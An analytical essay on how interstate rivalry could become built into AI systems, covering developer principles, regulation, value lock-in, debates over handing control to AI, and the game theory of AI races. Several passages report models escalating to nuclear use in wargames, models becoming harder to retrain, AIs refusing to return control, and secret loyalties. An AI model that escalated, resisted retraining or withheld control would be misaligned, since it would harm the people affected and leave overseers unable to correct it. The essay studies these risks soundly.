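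The largest American developers publish the principles they aim to train into their models. Anthropic's constitution, released in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Their guidance on politics is similar. Anthropic wants Claude to serve people across political divides as a judge or civil servant would, give balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its own opinions on them to itself. OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view, pursue no agenda of their own and describe the significant positions fairly.

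Anthropic warns against false balance where the evidence is clear, and OpenAI doesn't want a model to treat support for slavery as one view among several. Someone at each company therefore has to decide which questions are still open. An American developer following either company's guidelines in 1850 would probably have counted slavery among the contested questions, and many educated people would have admired the model for giving both sides a fair hearing. Nobody knows which of today's open questions will look like that later. The risk of treating a wrong as an open question is a stronger reason to worry about timing than any bias towards one country, because careful even-handedness doesn't prevent it.

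Anthropic seems aware of the problem. Its constitution, which it uses to train Claude, says that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic thereby concedes that it is writing Claude's values under conditions it would not choose. It doesn't follow that Anthropic should stop, since its competitors would also be wiser in such a civilisation.

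### What governments require

China has regulated generative AI services for the general public since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their systems may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A company whose service could influence public opinion must register its algorithm and undergo a security assessment. Even before releasing a model, companies therefore select training text, write refusals and filter answers with the assessment in mind. The rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

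The results are visible in some models, though it is hard to say how much comes from the law. Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. In English, it used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". This seems at odds with the UN voting study, in which DeepSeek was pro-American, but the two studies used different versions and asked different things. A model may follow the official line on China's own institutions, where the law is strict, and resemble its Western competitors on everything else. State-scripted text and the company's own caution would also make answers more favourable to China, and no study has separated their effects from those of the law.

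President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that developers shouldn't build into them. Companies may still sell any model to other customers. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing a model's instructions and specifications instead of changing its answers.

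In practice, the Chinese rules determine whether a service may launch to the public, while the American order has mainly produced new contract terms and requests for documents. There is little public evidence that the order has changed models' outputs. It could still have some effect outside government, since a company would rather train one model for all its customers than a separate one for federal agencies.

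China names the values it wants without claiming neutrality, while the United States claims neutrality but takes its order's example of bias from one side of a domestic dispute. A later administration could reverse what the order requires in practice by replacing that example with one from the other side and keeping the rest of the wording. Buyl and colleagues warned about this before the order was issued. They think neutrality is itself a political and cultural idea, so whoever defines it could abuse a rule that enforces it. They would rather have governments require openness about design choices and prevent a few companies from dominating the market.

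Media regulation can also affect what goes into training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European model filtered Russian state propaganda out of their Russian-language text. The paper cites the Latvian media regulator, which restricts access to sites linked to Russian state-controlled media. The paper argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics, including the war, so the remaining text reflects censorship more than what Russians think. The filter is a product of the present conflict between Russia and its neighbours, but the same reasoning would apply to any country that punished people for contradicting the government.

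### Serving one country

In the fourth route, a company decides that it owes a duty to its own country, and this affects who may use its model and for what purposes, even if the model's opinions play no part.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first". He gave as an example Anthropic's own rules, which since September 2025 have barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions, as well as customers in those regions. He also urged the government to bring the best models of every American frontier developer into the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

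He argues that the leading country will determine whether AI spreads democratic or authoritarian values. Whether a lead would achieve this is a question about the rivalry, but the ownership rule shows how a conflict can shape an AI system's effects without changing its training. For example, a Singapore firm that makes scheduling software for hospitals can't use Claude if its majority owner is Chinese, whatever its staff or owner think of the Chinese government. Even if Claude treats all its users even-handedly, Anthropic excludes some potential users on grounds of nationality.

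A duty to one's country also leaves open who speaks for the country. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued the government. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar safeguards.

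Both sides in this dispute said they were serving the United States. The government's position has some merit, because in a democracy elected officials and courts, rather than a supplier, normally decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic's position has merit where the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible, and a company is free to decline work. Neither restriction is a general objection to military AI. Amodei accepted lawful foreign intelligence work, so the first restriction protects Americans in particular. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models aren't reliable enough, so the second could lapse as the models improve.

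In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London explored how models might behave if governments relied on them in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, on a ladder Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic attacks were rare, but no model chose to give way, even when it was losing. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

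These results are alarming, but it isn't clear what they measure. Payne ran only twenty-one games, in which the models played each other with no advisers or generals to restrain them and no lives at stake. The models may reasonably have treated the exercise as a game. Much of their training text about nuclear crises is also Cold War strategy and fiction, in which escalation makes a better story. The games are poor evidence of how often an AI-advised government would use nuclear weapons, but they more strongly suggest that a model that is polite and even-handed in conversation can act ruthlessly when given an enemy.

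A much simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models short neutral accounts of historical disputes, along with each country's version of events. In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American version 81% of the time. Asking it to be unbiased made no real difference (83%), but when told to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese version 95% of the time. Given the same instruction, GigaChat, a Russian model that had also preferred the American version, chose the Chinese version every time.

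Each of these percentages is based on only 42 answers about 14 events, and the models are now old. It is also unsurprising that a model follows the role in its prompt. Still, a state that wants a partisan system can add a sentence to the prompt of a fairly neutral model, without controlling the training data or waiting for a new model. A developer that worked for years to remove national bias would still have to decide which governments may add that sentence, and for what purpose.

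### Telling a quarrel from a principle

People have often learned what they value by fighting over it, so what present conflicts leave in AI systems is not all contamination. Opposition to tyranny comes out of long conflicts with tyrants, and a model without it would be more useful to the next tyrant. If developers removed everything that a party to some dispute objects to, they would remove the belief that governments shouldn't torture people.

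Amodei is right to want some of these commitments built in. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in The Decoder, reports that he proposes making autonomous weapons, and any systems that direct them, subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He would also ban domestic use of such weapons. But his essay also calls for an alliance of democracies that shares supply chains and excludes its adversaries, which The Decoder describes as Cold War logic. A reader can accept the limits on weapons without accepting the alliance, and a developer should be able to explain which commitments belong to each.

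One way to tell them apart is to ask whether people on both sides would accept the commitment once the dispute had ended. In 1945 the Allied armies forbade their soldiers to fraternise with Germans, but abandoned the rule within months of victory. West Germany's constitution of 1949 opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. That clause was just as much a product of the war, but Germans and their former enemies have accepted it ever since.

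By this test, a rule that lets courts order a weapon to stand down does well. Americans and Chinese people could both want it if their governments were on good terms, and perhaps want it more if they weren't. Anthropic's ban on companies with Chinese owners does badly, because nobody would want it after a reconciliation. An embargo can still be right during a conflict, but the people who impose one should expect to lift it. The limit on surveillance falls in between. In its present form it protects Americans from their own government, so a Chinese citizen would have little reason to care about it. A rule against any government secretly profiling a whole population would do better.

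The test can't depend on the agreement of people who want to keep a power over others that the rule would take away. A dictator will never accept a rule that lets people remove him, and some slaveholders still rejected abolition after losing a war. The agreement of ordinary citizens in both countries is a better measure. Those citizens must also be free to disagree after the dispute ends. If one side wins and teaches the other's children to admire its principles, the children's acceptance proves very little.

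Vague principles are too easy to agree with. Almost everyone claims to oppose tyranny, including governments that practise it, and the official phrases DeepSeek repeated describe one-party rule as a kind of democracy. A principle has to be specific enough that someone could break it. "Citizens can vote their rulers out" and "a judge can order the police to release a prisoner" meet that standard, but "AI should reflect democratic values" doesn't, because each government can define those values for itself.

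A developer can't survey people living in a future peace, so it has to use substitutes. It can swap the countries in a rule and check whether it would still defend the rule. If a company thinks an American firm should refuse to help its government spy on everyone, it should think the same of a Chinese firm. It can also run such swaps on its models, as Martorell and colleagues did, with fairly encouraging results. All 24 models, American and Chinese, refused more often when a user wanted to take power from someone else than when the user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense. The refusal rate for taking power rose from 14% when the victim was one person to 41% when it was a whole society. These rates aren't high, and the developers may have copied one another's methods. But models from both sides of the rivalry already show something like a shared objection to seizing power.

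The constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Any developer could adopt this rule. A developer is less likely to use a rule against its opponents if the rule also restricts the developer.

Developers can put different commitments in different places. A company can write a ban on certain customers into its terms of service, with a date by which it must renew or drop the ban. It can put a government's military instructions into one contract for one version of the model. Neither needs to affect the general model's responses about Chinese people or war. Training is a better place for commitments that people on both sides could share, particularly if what a model learns in training proves hard to remove.

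## Whether built-in conflicts would last

If a company's model treats one country's citizens unfairly, and its replacement eight months later doesn't, the company has sold a defective product and owes something to the people it harmed. If nobody could ever remove the bias, the wrong would be lasting, and some of its victims would be people who weren't yet born at the launch. So the case for waiting depends less on how biased today's models are than on whether their biases would persist.

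A bias that wrongs 1,000 people a year will wrong about 670 in eight months. A 1% chance that the same bias lasts 10,000 years means 100,000 people wronged on average. But anyone can make the long-term harm look larger by assuming a long enough future, so the 1% needs support from a mechanism that others can examine.

### How values could become permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe such a mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any task as well as a person, would let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this would be feasible, not that it will happen, and their argument requires several conditions to hold at once.

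For a built-in conflict to last, the goals behind it have to survive. Computers can already copy a file without error and repair damaged copies from good ones. But a text can survive while its meaning changes. American judges, for example, still argue about which punishments are "cruel and unusual". Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing a mind along with the document, so that later officials could restart the original system and ask what the document meant. Perfect copying would also preserve any mistake in the goals, so someone must first build an AI that really has the intended ones, which nobody can yet do reliably.

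The institution also has to stay loyal to those goals. Dictators die, their heirs want other things, and soldiers change sides. AI staff wouldn't age, and the institution could restore them from stored copies if their goals began to drift. This works only if AI can do every job the institution depends on, and can learn about new circumstances while keeping the same goals. The institution would have to restore old copies often enough to keep its goals from changing, but not so often that it couldn't adapt.

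Finally, lock-in requires that no outsider be strong enough to overthrow the institution. The paper's main claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself, though a single state with an overwhelming lead might do this without their agreement. If someone gave reliable goals and a loyal institution a 50% chance each, and unchallengeable power a 5% chance given the other two, the chance of all three would be 1.25%. A biased chatbot therefore falls far short of lock-in, but hostility between states gives them more reason to seek the power that lock-in requires.

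In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill explains why it matters which values are dominant when this becomes possible. He thinks many of our values are contingent, and that people can change them easily at first but only with difficulty later. He compares society to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools. The US Constitution followed this pattern on a small scale, with ten amendments by the end of 1791 and only 17 since.

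MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown and gives much of the credit for Britain's 1807 ban on its slave trade to a campaign that a small group of Quakers began. He thinks slavery might have survived into the industrial age without that campaign. Historians disagree about how much the campaigners mattered. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery when it no longer suited British capitalism, and Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was thriving when Parliament acted. Enslaved people also helped force abolition by revolting, above all in Haiti in 1791.

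If Williams was right, economic change would have ended British slavery without the Quakers. But Brazil kept slavery until 1888, more than fifty years after Parliament voted to end it in most British colonies. So even if slavery was bound to end, the date could vary by fifty years, which was longer than many enslaved people lived.

### Reasons to doubt that anything lasts

Developers replace models within months and can retrain a model they dislike. Rival companies and governments want different things, so no single set of values dominates. Predictions of permanence also have a poor record. Hitler's Reich was supposed to last a thousand years and lasted twelve, and Francis Fukuyama's 1989 suggestion that liberal democracy might be the final form of government looks less likely now than it did then.

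These are good reasons to doubt any particular forecast of lock-in, but each has a weakness. Every regime that failed in the past depended on people who aged and changed their minds, and Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI to change that. Rivalry prevents one side from fixing its values everywhere, but two governments whose AI systems treat each other's citizens as enemies could sustain a conflict for a long time without either winning.

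*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that as models become more competent and more aware of their situation, their settled preferences will be harder for developers to reverse through retraining. Past some point, each reversal would do more damage to the model's general ability. The paper proposes testing this by measuring how much extra training it takes to reverse a refusal and how far the model's benchmark score falls as a result. These are still predictions, and current models change readily with further training. But replacing a model doesn't help much if the next one inherits the problem.

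### Four carriers that could outlast a model

**Training data.** Models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote or influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how this could entrench a false belief. In its mathematical model, many users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes measurements and also consults a shared AI, which pools all the users' beliefs. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on.

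Let n be the number of users, a the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and b the weight each user gives the AI. If n × a × b is greater than 1, the group is certain to miss the truth, however many new measurements people take. With 100 users, a and b need only be slightly above 0.1 for this to happen. If the product is 1 or less, the group is certain to find the truth. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust large groups less, check facts, and build models that learn from sources other than human opinion. They leave open how strongly these tendencies counteract this effect.

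The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. On each of four topics, the copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their views. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on every topic, and this result held across eight runs. The copies deferred to the authority partly because the researchers had told them how much to trust it.

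The evidence from real people is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward on each of the three dates a new version arrived. Among the heaviest users, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using new versions for narrower tasks.

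A company can train many successive models on one document of written principles, and competitors can copy it. Of the ways a conflict could pass to later models, these principles are the easiest to correct, because outsiders can read them and the company can rewrite them in a week. How models interpret them is harder to correct. If an existing model grades a new model's answers against the principles, its reading of a vague phrase can pass to the new model even after the company has rewritten the phrase.

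Governments keep military and administrative systems for decades. The US Air Force still flies bombers built in the early 1960s, and a list of hostile countries in an air-defence system could outlast several generations of the AI that reads it. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and was writing in his own name, argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Automated forces and offices, along with revenue from data centres, could free them from that need. The need for cooperation has also helped old hostilities fade. Allied soldiers widely ignored the ban on fraternising with Germans, but an automated border force would keep enforcing such a rule until someone changed it.

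**The distribution of power.** Whoever gains a decisive lead during a conflict can choose the data, principles and weapons that come afterwards, so the resulting distribution of power can survive a complete change of software. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post on routes to an AI-enabled totalitarian regime, lists secret loyalties in AI systems, open loyalties, better surveillance, and successful alignment to bad values. Inspectors might find a secret loyalty by auditing a model, but an audit won't help much against a system that openly and faithfully serves a tyrant, because the tyrant wants it to work that way. Fixing that would require taking power away from people who already have it.

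### A visa office after a crisis

Imagine that a government, during a crisis, trains a model to treat a rival state's citizens as suspect and gives it to the officers who screen visa applications. Ten thousand people apply from the rival state, and ten of them mean harm. The model recommends refusing 3,000, the officers agree, and the government trains the next model on their decisions. At least 2,990 of those refusals were mistakes, but the records can't show this, because the people who were refused never arrived.

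The officers then behave like the users in Qiu and colleagues' model. They see the successor flag many of the rival's citizens, take this as independent evidence, and refuse a tenth of the people the successor would have admitted. The next successor is trained on those decisions, and the cycle repeats. The refusal rate rises from 30% to 37% with the first successor, 43% with the second and 59% with the fifth. This can happen even if the crisis ended long before and nobody who trained the fifth successor feels any hostility.

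The government can correct this at several points. It could put the wartime instruction in the model's prompt, with an end date, instead of training it in. Officers could record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, which would stop much of the double counting. Clerks could mark each refusal as a crisis decision, so the successor's developers can leave it out. Before releasing the successor, testers could submit the same thousand files twice, changing only the nationality. This would show how much nationality matters, though not whether the suspicion is justified.

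To learn that, the government would have to admit some flagged applicants at random, excluding anyone against whom it has specific evidence. If 1% of the remaining applicants were dangerous and every dangerous person caused an incident, the chance of admitting 500 people without an incident would be less than 1%. Few ministers would agree to this, because they would be blamed for even one attack and get no credit if there were none.

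The model's scores get harder to correct once airlines, banks and allied governments have copied them. Each copy then has to be corrected separately, and the visa office may not know who has one. If the government also gains from the hostility and no court can overrule it, nobody with the power to order a correction would want one. That would make correction harder still, although the technical repair would be as easy as before.

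### Delaying commitment instead of capability

If commitments last longer than models, a developer could keep building more capable systems and postpone the commitments. Sick people would get new treatments sooner than under a halt, and society could still decide on the commitments later. There are several ways to do this, all more complicated than they sound.

A company can make its principles revisable, with a published procedure and a date for review, but someone has to hold the power to revise them. If whoever controls the company can change anything, a person who seizes control can remove the rule against helping with coups. But making all the principles permanent would leave any mistakes in place. It seems better to make a few limits on seizing power very hard to alter and leave most other principles open to revision.

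An expiry date works only if people don't keep extending or removing it. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two, including the one used for the bulk collection of phone records, lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. An expiry date is therefore more effective if renewal requires a large majority, or if the system stops working unless it is renewed.

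Pluralistic alignment means training AI to serve people with different values instead of one average set. It suits a divided society and could keep minority views from disappearing. But Qiu and colleagues warn that fitting a model to each user merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and their result doesn't depend on how many people take part. Some decisions also can't be plural, such as whether a visa office admits or refuses an applicant.

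MacAskill and others have also proposed a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice, to give people time to discover moral mistakes they can't yet see. But somebody would have to stop impatient states and companies from acting in the meantime, and an authority strong enough to do that might not step down when the reflection ended.

These measures deal fairly well with training data and written principles, and they can help with administrative systems if governments write them into contracts. They do much less about the distribution of power. A company or state that builds a far more capable system immediately gains power over others, even if it has promised to decide nothing permanent for fifty years. Delaying commitment can therefore replace a delay in capability only while no one leads by enough to break that promise safely.

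### The argument over handing control to AI

Giving AI lasting authority over human affairs would be an unusually large commitment, and people in the industry argued about it openly in late 2026. Critics call the idea "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes it as a future in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. She quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't prefer this outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and who thought it much better than everyone dying. She asks at what point most of humanity would get to consent.

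In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a New York Times column in Bulgarian translation, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China the unrivalled superpower. Pressing it would bring them new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, but they could never take back the control they gave up. He thinks technologists are offering a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place. The comparison shows that people may object to losing control even when the new ruler treats them well.

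The blogger Scott Alexander has argued for handover. Teslo quotes him as saying that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. She doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, gives a different reason for handover, which is that AI might otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of people alive in the 21st century. It argues that any handover should go to AIs that reflect carefully and revise their views. On this argument, an obedient AI could do more to preserve present conflicts than an independent one. But an AI that corrects our moral mistakes might also change beliefs we were right about, and after a handover nobody could overrule it.

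The heads of the leading companies reject handover. On 4 November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported Altman's view that the need to keep people in control "should ultimately constrain AI progress". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over humanity's future.

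OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. This would let companies compare progress, but perplexity doesn't measure how much control people still have. OpenAI also leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't explain how society would decide.

Axios reported in November that rival executives were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligence. Amodei called the claims about free will "absurd", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Amodei's answer matches his earlier public statements. Mowshowitz also thinks the accusation was uncharitable at best, since anyone who uses an AI coding assistant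 already lets it make some decisions.

A handover could also happen without anyone choosing it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball, again speaking only for himself, imagines companies whose AI does almost everything better than people can. Human managers only slow such a company down, so its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI. If this happens across the economy, people lose control of commerce without having voted to give it up.

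Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. For example, visa officers who sign every refusal but can't tell whether the model's advice is honest have handed over trust, even though they still make the decisions. This could become common. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warns in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that researchers may learn less from reading a model's written reasoning as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Kokotajlo wants decision-makers to track whether and when they are handing off. Mowshowitz recounts that Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, wants governments to receive reports on how far companies have automated AI development.

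Mowshowitz opposes handover but points out that opposing it isn't a plan. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes people can use monitoring and well-aligned AI to keep dangerous AI in check. That would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to handover that Mowshowitz knows of is at least as bad.

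The alternatives also risk lock-in. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, the Harvard Salient's critical report on the Harvard lecture behind Ball's essay, objects that his remedies could confine knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps lead to nationalising the industry. Humans would stay in charge, but very few of them would hold power. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two in control. This would spread power more widely, but it wouldn't remove the competitive pressure Ball describes, which can exist without a single ruler.

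*three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a forum post, suggests that AIs might later hand decisions back, and that people therefore shouldn't dismantle their own institutions. Keeping courts, parliaments and officials who can work without AI would be a small burden compared with the harm of losing them. But these institutions would also need a way to penalise AIs for refusing to hand back control. A parliament without soldiers, staff or revenue independent of the AI could do little to enforce its request.

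## How rivalry between states changes the choice

A government that trusted its rivals to wait would have much less reason to hurry its own companies. Without that trust, its best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and they face the same problem. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the position of AI companies and countries "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer slowing down together but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by continuing, whatever the other does, so neither can believe the other's promise to stop. Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends mainly on how dangerous the race is.

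### A game between two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or halt. In this example, which uses invented numbers, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a tie 0. If either state races, both also bear an expected loss K, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do to each state. If that harm is 100, a 6% chance makes K equal to 6, and a 14% chance makes it 14. The table shows each state's payoff.

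| The state's choice | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −10 − K |
| Race | 10 − K | −K |

When K is 6, a state whose rival halts gets 4 by racing and 0 by halting. If the rival races, the state gets −6 by racing and −16 by halting. In this prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get −6 each, although each would get 0 if both halted.

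When K is 14, racing against a halted rival gives −4, which is worse than the 0 from halting. Against a racing rival, racing is still better, because it gives −14 and halting gives −24. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does, and both would rather halt together than race together. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, so each would rather hunt rabbits if the other does.

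In the stag hunt, a state's decision depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to halt. Halting is better when that probability, q, is greater than 10/K. This threshold is about 71% when K is 14 and 50% when K is 20.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, describes the same switch. In its model, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also concludes that states face a problem of trust. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first, assumptions that often lead people to favour racing.

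*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, which amounts to setting K at zero. The paper's reason for leaving the term out is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misalignment lies in the future. That may well be how officials think, but it doesn't show that they are right.

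Tan (2025) poses a more serious challenge in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that even an enormous danger won't stop a race that has already begun. Because a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, it cancels out when either of them compares racing with waiting. Similarly, K appears in both entries in the right-hand column of the table, so a state with a racing rival gains 10 by racing too, however large K is. Tan's argument is consistent with a game of trust because he assumes that the rival is already racing. He recounts that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the period before a race starts and find that restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

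Tan proposes making developers liable for disasters and having the winner share the prize. Sharing also works in the invented game. If the winner gave up enough that winning was worth 4 and losing −4, a K of 6 would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### If two racers are more dangerous than one

In the table, one racer is as dangerous as two. This assumption would be roughly true if the danger came from whoever finished first and a rival close behind didn't make the leader less careful. Other assumptions can produce a different game.

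If each state that races adds a danger of 14, two racing states create a danger of 28. A state whose rival is racing then gets −28 by racing and −24 by halting, so it should halt even if the rival doesn't.

A close race may also lead both sides to cut corners. Suppose one state racing alone creates a danger of 6, but two states racing create a danger of 20. Each state then does better by racing if its rival halts (4 instead of 0) and by halting if its rival races (−16 instead of −20). This is the game of chicken, in which each side gains by appearing too reckless to stop.

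If the danger is 8 with one racer and 14 with two, the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A joint race is as dangerous as it was in the stag hunt, but a state racing alone can take more care, so each is tempted to race while the other waits. A government therefore needs to estimate both how dangerous the race is without it and how much danger it would add by joining.

### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

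*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a more detailed game between a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either races or pauses. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if either state loses control of its system. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). C can be greater than 1, so losing control can be much worse than losing the race. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing always keeps control.

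The figures below follow from the paper's formulas and show how large C has to be to change a state's best choice when two states are equally capable.

| Case | Race whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, result fairly predictable | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, result less predictable | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
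| Winner's advantage of 0.7, result fairly predictable | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

A moratorium can therefore serve both states' interests if they trust each other and the harm from losing control is somewhat greater than the benefit of winning. If the harm is much greater, they don't need to trust each other. The last column is included because pausing makes this world safer even when the rival races, since the careful state might still win. In the first case, a careful state has an 18% chance of winning against an equal rival.

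Unequal states can also fail to pause together, but in a different way. A large lead may make the leader more careful and its rival more reckless. Suppose the frontrunner would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice, with the other conditions as in the top row. The frontrunner should always pause, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard should race unless C is above about 3.9, since cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

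The model's moratorium is closer to an agreement to build superintelligence slowly and safely than to a ban, because one state still wins when both pause. Such an agreement is easier for a state to accept than a ban. One of the model's variables measures how hard it is to predict the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. The 15% is their own judgement, drawn from surveys in which researchers gave widely varying answers.

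They acknowledge other limits. There are only two states, each chooses only once, and each acts as a single person would, whereas a real president has an election to think about. They also note that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue that perceived danger is rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order that developers share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

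*The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay by the same group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that the major powers still seem to value the prize more than they fear the danger. The model does show that a moratorium need not go against a state's interests, but whether it would go against those of the United States or China today depends on numbers that nobody has.

### Why enmity leads to carelessness

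A government can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why hostile competitors would choose to be less careful. In its model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

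Skill varies at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams are close in skill and a little recklessness can decide the race. Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival improves its expected result by s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has only made disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

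s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n).

(If this comes to more than 1, teams take every precaution.) Safety therefore falls as enmity rises. With two teams and μ = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |

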